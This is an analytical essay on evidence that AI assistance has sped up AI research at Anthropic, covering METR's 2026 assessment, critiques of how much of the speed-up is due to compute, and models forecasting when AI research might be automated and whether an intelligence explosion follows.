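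The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 assumes that METR chose the right way to analyse the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval leaves out a good deal of uncertainty, mostly on the low side. At 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

Mowshowitz reports that an earlier Anthropic system card gave an estimate of about 1.7, and that adding unreleased internal models raised it to 1.9. Including these models makes the assessment more informative than one based on public data, but outsiders cannot test some of the models that matter most to the result.

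The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest for AI companies to train their models on. Epoch AI similarly warned that an earlier acceleration may have been smaller on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Greenblatt expects research taste to be one of the last obstacles to full automation, so a doubled pace of progress on well-specified tasks need not mean that AIs are approaching full automation twice as fast.

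Better tests may not be available soon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's results for public models and warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Anthropic's threshold and its August risk report

Whether the true figure is slightly below or slightly above 2 matters because of a rule Anthropic set for itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do, defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets it under two conditions:

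- It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- This is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The first condition covers the total pace of progress, whatever the cause, and the second requires only a plausible link to AI. So Anthropic could be over the threshold if progress were twice as fast, even if AI alone accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times.

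In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had in mid-July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases. The company said the boost to its research was significant but less than a doubling.

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the unpublished figures that, by one leading indicator, progress had become 1.97 times as fast. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

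METR seems right about this. The uncertainty in its own assessment is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public sentence would probably have imagined something well below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

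METR had anticipated the problem in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed, partly because its own tests had shown that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields. But it objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of "substantial AI R&D acceleration before its full automation". Greenblatt's argument concerns the same possibility, which a company would not notice if it watched only for full automation.

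During the autumn, Anthropic came closer to saying publicly that it had met the threshold. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before his November post, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. In early November, Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that it might imminently meet the threshold.

### The jump with Mythos Preview

A faster average rise over a year could come from a steadily faster pace or from one large jump. If the index had kept rising at 15 points a year and a single model had added another 14 points, the index would still have risen 29 points that year.

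Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was a large jump in capability. Anthropic credited the jump to human research, not to help from AI. In the first weeks, staff made several claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a human had specified.

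The timing supports Anthropic's explanation. Earlier, weaker AIs helped to build Mythos Preview. Greenblatt thought AI made engineers about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026. Even if the whole staff had sped up that much, his April formula would give an overall speed-up of only 1.14. A labour speed-up of 3, the top of the range that the productivity evidence supports for that spring, would give 1.55. So AI help at that time could have contributed to the jump but probably did not cause most of it.

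Some observers thought that Mythos Preview was simply a larger model, trained with more computing power than the earlier Opus models. Such a jump might not repeat, and later progress could return to roughly its old pace. METR found that training compute does not explain the acceleration as a whole, but compute could still explain part of the Mythos jump.

Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with progress otherwise continuing as before, because they continue to rise along the steeper line. With public models alone, he says, one can argue that there was only a jump and not a change in pace.

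A reader of the assessment redrew METR's chart in several ways with the help of Claude Opus 5.5. The reader agrees in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) that a jump alone does not fit the data, but finds that the data match quite well if Mythos brought a jump and progress was then 1.63 times as fast as before it. By Greenblatt's April formula, AI could make overall progress 1.63 times as fast by making staff 3.3 times as fast, well short of the 5.3 times needed to double overall progress.

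dprkay also points out that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and takes this to mean that each pair shares the same pretraining. The models in each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If that is correct, the chart contains fewer independent results than it seems to, and it is harder to tell a jump from a steeper slope.

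### An earlier acceleration at OpenAI

Anthropic's acceleration also looks less unusual given that the rest of the industry sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the first *reasoning models*, which companies train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

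In a comment on METR's assessment, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which pulled ahead of its competitors. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar that year, but their trend became about twice as steep in late 2025, which is visible on the public index without any unreleased models. On this account, each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and none is improving at four times the original pace.

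Few people attributed the first change to AI assistance, because coding agents in 2024 were not good enough to have caused it. So nostalgebraist asks why the second change could not also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic adopting it later than OpenAI.

This could explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers. If OpenAI had already doubled its pace in 2024, the industry was improving quickly well before October 2025, so the later change stands out less. Totals can mislead for revenue too. In Todd's figures from the spring, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster largely because Anthropic made up more of it.

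METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it thinks factors other than AI help probably mattered more in late 2025. Its claim about AI concerns the *current* acceleration, or why Anthropic is still improving at the faster pace. But the fact that a faster pace has lasted is weak evidence that AI is sustaining it, because OpenAI kept up its own faster pace after 2024 without much help from AI, at least at first.

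Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a middle position. He accepts that AI has greatly increased the labour available for research at Anthropic, and he therefore expects full automation sooner. But he thinks some of the recent speed-up happened because progress was easier than before, citing the gains from reinforcement learning as an example.

If reinforcement learning caused the change, Anthropic's index should follow its new, steeper line and eventually flatten as the easiest gains run out. If AI help caused it and keeps growing, the line should keep getting steeper. A year of noisy scores is too short to tell which explanation is right, especially with a jump in the middle.

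### The 80% attributed to AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted the reasons, so the public cannot follow how METR reached that number. That leaves METR's confidence that growth in training compute was not the cause, the interviews, and the general record of how much Anthropic's staff use Claude.

The interviews do show that AI changed how people work. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article about Tadepalli's critique, repeats several of the staff quotations. One researcher says people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another says they are now held up only by ideas and computing power, not by code.

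Tadepalli's critique begins from this last point, because the extra experiments need chips. He uses Greenblatt's April formula for software progress, with exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on experiment compute. If AI makes staff K times as fast, each additional chip adds more software progress than before, because researchers have more good uses for it. With K = 3, it adds about 1.8 times as much (3^0.55). If chips cost the same however many the company uses, it should keep adding them to research until the benefit of one more falls back to its old level. In the formula, this happens when experiment compute has also grown K-fold.

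Software progress is then K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. Going by the exponents, labour contributes 55% of the increase and compute 45%. Tadepalli splits METR's 80% in these proportions, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute. METR had already attributed the remaining 20% to other causes.

The weak point, which Tadepalli acknowledges, is the assumption that chips always cost the same. To run more experiments, Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them away from training its final models and serving customers, and both become more expensive the more it does them. The table shows the formula's results for a labour speed-up of 3 if each doubling of experiment compute raises the cost of adding more.

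| Rise in the cost of extra compute with each doubling | Growth in experiment compute | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tadepalli's assumption) | 3.0 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 81% | 64% |
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 85% | 68% |

Tadepalli's main claim, that AI's share is below half, therefore fails in this model if the cost rises by more than about 15% with each doubling, which seems quite likely for a company short of chips. His more general claim, that compute accounts for a substantial part of the joint effect, is better supported. It is true in every row, and AI would account for 80% of the effect only if the cost rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling.

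He gives further reasons to doubt that compute's part was small. Anthropic might have been slow to move chips into research, but by his calculation this could make compute's part small only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. He would be "shocked" by that, because he thinks leading AI companies worry constantly about how to divide their chips. A larger weight on labour would also make METR's figure more plausible. But Epoch AI's estimates suggest that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, so if they spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's weight should be below 0.55. And if labour and compute are harder to substitute than the formula assumes, as the staff quotations suggest, AI's share of the joint effect stays under 75% even when the cost quadruples with each doubling.

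METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. Suppose that AI makes staff 2.05 times as fast and the company responds by increasing experiment compute 2.05-fold. Greenblatt's full formula gives the following speed-ups:

| | Experiment compute unchanged | Experiment compute 2.05 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI help | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| With AI help | 1.32 | 1.70 |

If the company added the compute only because AI had made it useful, then without AI it would be in the top left corner, and the whole 1.70 is due to AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted this way. If the chips were coming anyway, because Anthropic's revenue was growing and its suppliers were finishing new data centres, then the speed without AI would have been 1.25, and AI made progress only 1.36 times as fast (1.70 divided by 1.25). Some observers pointed to a very large cluster of Amazon's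 chips that became available to Anthropic in the second half of 2025, about when Anthropic's trend changed. Outsiders don't know how much of the cluster went to experiments, or what Anthropic would have done with it if its researchers had still been writing their own code.

Extra compute matters to Greenblatt's argument mainly because it reduces the labour speed-up needed to explain a given overall speed-up. To produce an overall speed-up of 1.7, AI has to make staff 3.7 times as fast without extra compute, but only 2.05 times as fast if compute grew in proportion. The second figure is close to the middle estimate of about 2 from the productivity evidence for the spring, and not very far above Greenblatt's own 1.55. Cotra's figure of around 10 depends on experiment compute staying on its old path. So Tadepalli's account makes METR's assessment much easier to reconcile with the trials and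 surveys, even if his exact percentages are wrong.

It also weakens Davidson's claim that the doubling rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck view, since extra chips may have caused much of the doubling. METR foresaw no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months, but Tadepalli reads this as a sign that Anthropic can buy or reassign more. On his account, people who credit AI progress almost entirely to AI labour underestimate how much limits on research compute would slow it.

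### Evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

If AI help is now the main cause of faster progress, other companies that use it heavily should be speeding up too. In November 2026 OpenAI published a report on the acceleration of its own research. Researchers' use of AI and the amount of code they produced had both risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had barely changed.

The number of experiments at OpenAI barely changed even though code became much easier to write, which suggests that writing code was not what limited it. The limit could be chips, or the time people need to decide what to run and to interpret the results. Anthropic staff, by contrast, described trying many more ideas at once.

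Research could have sped up even though the count stayed flat, because one experiment may be ten times as large as another, and Greenblatt has long argued that better engineering lets a company learn more from each run. But usage and code are poor measures of the speed-up, because the OpenAI figures show that both can grow several-fold while a measure closer to research hardly changes.

Google DeepMind gave the clearest negative answer, reporting in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

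The contrast with Anthropic could be real, since Greenblatt had already guessed in April that AI was speeding up DeepMind much less. It could also come from how progress was measured, because each company built its own index and chose which tests to include. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on such choices, so one company's steady line and the other's steeper one might reflect a smaller difference than the headlines suggest.

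Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains. Things may have changed since October, when DeepMind was about to release several models in quick succession. But the October report is better evidence for the size of the effect, because Kavukcuoglu's remark came without a measurement, and AI can be a major factor in how a company works without yet changing the pace of progress much.

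### Public discoveries

All of these figures come from companies that decide what to publish. In an August 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush instead used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had sped up discovery.

Anyone can repeat this kind of check, and it counts results instead of opinions or lines of code. But the counts need careful interpretation, because the number of reported security flaws depends on how hard people look, and a rise in new theorems may show only that AIs have become good at problems with checkable answers. The note also came out before some of the most striking results, including the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem that autumn.

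Algorithms are the closest of the three to AI research. But the algorithms that matter most here make training more efficient, and AI companies mostly keep those secret. If AI were finding them much faster than people used to, the public would be slow to find out.

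## What partial speed-ups imply for the timing of an intelligence explosion

Forecasters who agree that AI has sped up AI research can still disagree about when AIs will be able to do all of it and whether an intelligence explosion will follow. These two questions are largely independent. Someone could expect full automation in 2027 followed by steady progress, or full automation in 2040 followed by an explosion within months. A measured speed-up is mostly evidence about when full automation will arrive. Whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

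### When the loop sustains itself

Suppose AIs do all the research and the company's stock of chips stays fixed. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easier improvements have already been made, so the next doubling takes more work. If it takes less than twice as much work, it will be finished in less time than the last one.

The returns parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, determines which of these wins. One doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the work needed for each successive doubling grows by the same factor. Since the workforce doubles each time,

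time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) / 2

The table applies this to a company whose first doubling takes six months.

| r | Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | Second doubling | Third | Fifth | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12 months | 24 months | 96 months | 15.5 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
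| 1.4 | 1.6 times | 4.9 months | 4.0 months | 2.7 months | 21 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 1.5 months | 17 months |

After full automation, each doubling comes faster than the one before if r is above 1, while an r below 1 gives a burst of progress that fades. The formula can't hold forever, because at r = 2 it implies infinitely many doublings within 21 months. Eventually software will approach physical limits and r will fall below 1.

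While humans still do part of the research, better software adds less to the workforce. Write φ for the number of times total research labour doubles when software efficiency doubles. Under full automation φ is 1, and before that it is usually lower. Without extra chips or staff, progress accelerates only if

φ × r > 1

With an r of 1.4, φ has to exceed 0.71 for each doubling to take less time than the last. At a φ of 0.5, each doubling takes 16% longer, and at 0.8, each takes 6% less time. A higher r lowers the threshold, so the loop could start to sustain itself well before full automation. If r is below 1, even full automation is normally not enough.

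Below the threshold, AI still makes research faster, and progress can accelerate as long as the company keeps buying chips and hiring people. Anthropic was doing both while its progress sped up, so a doubled pace there doesn't prove that the loop would keep going if the company stopped growing.

### Estimates of r

One way to estimate r is to compare how fast software efficiency has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubles twice a year while effort doubles once, r is about 2. If effort instead doubles three times a year, r is about 0.67.

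Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, used this approach. For language models, it started from estimates that training efficiency doubled about every eight months and the cost efficiency of running them about every four, and settled on six months for both. It concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1. But in the study it cites on algorithms in general, close to half of all classes of algorithm had become essentially no more efficient on very large problems over several decades.

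The main recent review of the evidence is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Its authors include Davidson, Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The review relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. The 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1.

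To work out how fast progress would accelerate, Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation. With A for software efficiency and E for research labour,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ describes how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This growth rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

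Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as doublings of training efficiency have recently, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

That result depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the usual view (shared by Chan and colleagues) that researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r, the tenfold increase takes nearly two years if λ is 1 and about 2.7 years if λ is 0.7.

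On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump in labour when AIs take over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AIs need about as much compute to run as current ones.

Growth in computing power is a bigger problem for these estimates. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers, over a period when compute was also growing rapidly. Some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from the extra compute, and Chan and colleagues warn that this would make the estimates of r too high for a period when compute stays fixed.

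Greenblatt's April formula gives a sense of the possible error. Suppose experiment compute grew in step with the number of researchers, and labour contributes 55% of the combined effect. An r of 1.2 to 1.9 then falls to between 0.66 and 1.05 when only labour grows. Most of that range is below 1, where full automation would produce a large one-time gain and then a slowdown.

Other omissions bias the estimates downward. The estimates mostly leave out improvements made after pretraining, and they treat a better AI as equivalent to more copies of a worse one, although a thousand mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one excellent researcher has. Taken at face value, the central estimates make the intelligence explosion I.J. Good described somewhat more likely than not, but the correction for compute alone is large enough to reverse that conclusion.

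Two further limits don't appear in the equation. Large training runs can take three months or more, which restricts how often a company can produce a new generation of models. It can keep improving a finished model in the meantime. The supply of internet text is also growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. AI research is less limited by data than fields such as biology, because AIs can test a change to a training method and learn from the result.

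Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They want governments to collect the figures that would settle the matter, including how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AIs.

### The AI Futures Project's November update

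The November 2026 update by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues is mostly about dates. Its main milestone is the *superhuman AI researcher*, which arrives when a company would do better with only its AIs than with a team of the world's best human researchers and no AIs. This is closer to parity than to full automation, because humans working alongside the AIs might still add a lot. Its forecast for this milestone is therefore most naturally compared with Greenblatt's April median for parity, which is early 2031.

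The update starts from the AI-caused speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures. If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold acceleration, its speed-up is 1.74 when the acceleration is divided proportionally (2^0.8), or 1.8 when the added pace is divided (1 + 0.8 × 1). With METR's figure of 1.9 for the capability index, the proportional method gives 1.67.

So the result depends much more on the inputs than on the method. With the same 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total implies an AI-caused speed-up between 1.2 and 2.4.

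The forecasters then recreated the *AI 2027* scenario in their current model to see when it would have reached 1.7. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, it would have done so around April 2027, hence the five-month lead.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which they later revised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rapid takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because new models had done so well on METR's tasks. In August, the AI Futures Project wrote that its timelines had shortened only slightly since April. Kokotajlo, whose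 forecasts were the most aggressive, at the time gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The November update uses several methods to predict when that milestone will arrive.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July 2027, or September allowing for uncertain parameters |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
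| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each point on the capability index | December 2027, or July if nearly all the gain came in the past year |
| Extend the labour speed-ups that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's toy model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only runs in which AI's speed-up is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

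The straight-line methods don't allow for further acceleration from AI, which makes them conservative in one respect. But they aren't independent of each other, because they all draw on roughly a year of figures from Anthropic, including staff reports that are probably too high.

Davidson's model has a different weakness, which is that it predicts superintelligence in about a year only if software improvements alone can sustain an accelerating loop. The forecasters infer that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive along the way, in 2027. Anyone who thinks r is below 1, so that the loop would not keep accelerating, can accept the model without accepting that date.

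The February date deserves the least weight. Fewer than 4% of the runs behind Kokotajlo's August forecast had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November, so selecting the runs that match leaves those with the model's most extreme settings. In the typical selected run, AIs already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The model could match METR's number for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

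The forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. In April, Greenblatt's median for that second milestone was the second half of 2034. The forecasters published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

### Slower forecasts and published criticism

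Nine months earlier, METR's own staff had published a much slower forecast in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its model is deliberately conservative and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's. If compute and algorithms keep improving at early-2026 rates, the model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. That is a stricter milestone than a superhuman AI researcher, so the real gap between the two forecasts is less than five years. Most of the model's simulations still show AI research output growing 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, so the disagreement is mainly about timing.

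In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most described a similar path, in which AIs first become very good at coding and then gradually take over research, with humans eventually becoming the bottleneck. They agreed that AIs might one day improve themselves recursively, but disagreed about when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

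Those interviews are weak evidence about how likely an explosion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, some of them recruited because they had already written about the subject. The split between academics and company researchers is also hard to interpret, because those at companies know more about recent progress but have more reason to believe in it.

People with shorter timelines have recently forecast AI progress more accurately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take between six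 and eighteen. But these results measure the pace of AI progress and not r directly, and AI probably contributed little to that progress for most of the period.

Some people who accept METR's findings still think the November update goes too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility, but that some people now mistakenly treat it as the expected outcome.

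The most detailed criticism comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He largely endorsed METR's report when it came out but became less comfortable with it over the next two weeks. He argues that extra experiment compute explains much of the acceleration, and he makes two other points that bear on the forecasts.

He points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. To get from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field, a company may need data from fields where feedback is slow and success is hard to define. The AI Futures Project treats this step as more AI research, which a superhuman AI researcher would do quickly. People with long timelines usually dispute that assumption, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. This weakens the 35–65% estimate for top-expert-dominating AI but doesn't affect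 the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

Tadepalli also argues that the labour speed-ups behind the short timelines are implausible. The reported figure of 12 comes from informal polls in which Anthropic staff answered with emoji reactions. But even if staff were only 7 times as fast, the figure he had used previously, Greenblatt's formula implies that a company would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than give up its AIs. It would also rather lose 98% of its researchers, if the benefit of extra staff grows with the square root of their number. Tadepalli doubts that many Anthropic researchers would agree.

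OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speed-up of about 1.3 and an overall speed-up of 1.10 to 1.12.

These figures understate AI's total contribution because they are measured relative to GPT-5.2, which was already helping researchers. Greenblatt thought AI made engineers about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, when GPT-5.2 was one of the best models available. Multiplying his estimate by the labour speed-up relative to GPT-5.2 gives a total labour speed-up of about 1.8 and an overall speed-up of 1.25. The overall figure is still far below 1.7, although OpenAI's researchers may be getting less from AI than Anthropic's.

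Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questions whether benchmark trends describe real research. He compares the time horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies with horizons extrapolated from METR's tests. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times as long as either company's.

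If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would only push the forecast dates back by about a year and a half, at METR's recent rate of tenfold growth a year. But Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. His comparison counts most against forecasts that use time horizons, and less against the November forecasts, which mostly used research taste, automation levels and reported speed-ups.

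### If AI's share were half as large

With compute at a constant price, Tadepalli attributed 44% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, a little over half of METR's 80%. If the true share is 40%, AI makes progress 1.32 times as fast (2^0.4), and other causes multiply that by about 1.5, for a total speed-up of about 2. How much a forecast changes depends on whether it uses AI's contribution or the total pace.

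The full model changes most, because the AI Futures Project selected its runs by AI's contribution. If AI's speed-up was 1.2 in May and 1.32 in November, the gain grew from 20% to 32% in six months. If it kept growing by the same proportion, it would take another ten months to reach 70%, a speed-up of 1.7. On the curve Greenblatt drew in 2025, the step from 1.32 to 1.7 takes eight months. The model's February 2027 date would therefore move to the last months of 2027, or later if the subsequent steps also slowed.

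The research-taste forecast is based on the total pace, so it stays the same as long as the other causes persist. If they stopped now, progress would fall from 2 times the old pace to 1.32 times, and the remaining 8 to 10 months would become 12 to 15.

| Forecast | Published date | With half of METR's share for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, selected runs | February 2027 | Eight to ten months later, or more |
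| Research taste | July to September 2027 | Unchanged if the other causes persist, four to five months later if they stop |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Unchanged |
| Gain per point on the index | July or December 2027 | The July date moves later, since it assumes a large recent gain from AI |
| Staff reports | Mid-2028 | Unchanged on paper, about four months later if reports are too high by the same ratio |
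| Davidson's toy model | 2027 | About four months later if the wait is inversely proportional to the starting pace |

The figure for staff reports assumes that the true labour speed-up is 2.05 instead of 3.7, as Greenblatt's formula implies, and that reported speed-ups keep tripling every seven months, as they did between March and October. All these changes are rough estimates, but only the full model's date moves by more than about half a year. Halving AI's share therefore isn't enough to bring back the timelines of early 2026. One would also have to doubt that progress has doubled in speed, or that research taste will keep improving at the recent rate.

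Greenblatt's own curve gives a similar result. If AI's speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 shows how far along the curve Anthropic is, a superhuman coder arrives around July 2027. With a speed-up of 1.32, it arrives in the spring of 2028. Both dates are well before spring 2030, his median forecast from April for an Automated Coder.

AI's share matters more for whether the loop can sustain itself. If software progress at Anthropic has been 2.5 times as fast as normal since April, as a doubling of overall progress requires, then software efficiency has doubled about 3.9 times in seven months. Using METR's figure for AI's share, the labour speed-up rose from Greenblatt's 1.55 to 3.7 in that time. Under the square-root rule that Tadepalli uses, that rise is equivalent to a 5.7-fold increase in the number of researchers, or 2.5 doublings. Dividing 2.5 by 3.9 gives a φ of about 0.65, just short of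 the threshold of 0.71 for an r of 1.4. With half of METR's share, the labour speed-up rose only to 2.05, and φ is about 0.2.

These values of φ are probably too high, because they count gains that came partly from larger training runs as software gains. They also combine one person's guess for April with an inference for November. Still, METR's share is consistent with the September judgement that the threshold is near, while with half that share Anthropic would be far below it. If r is 1.9, the threshold falls to 0.53, and Anthropic would already have passed it on METR's figures.
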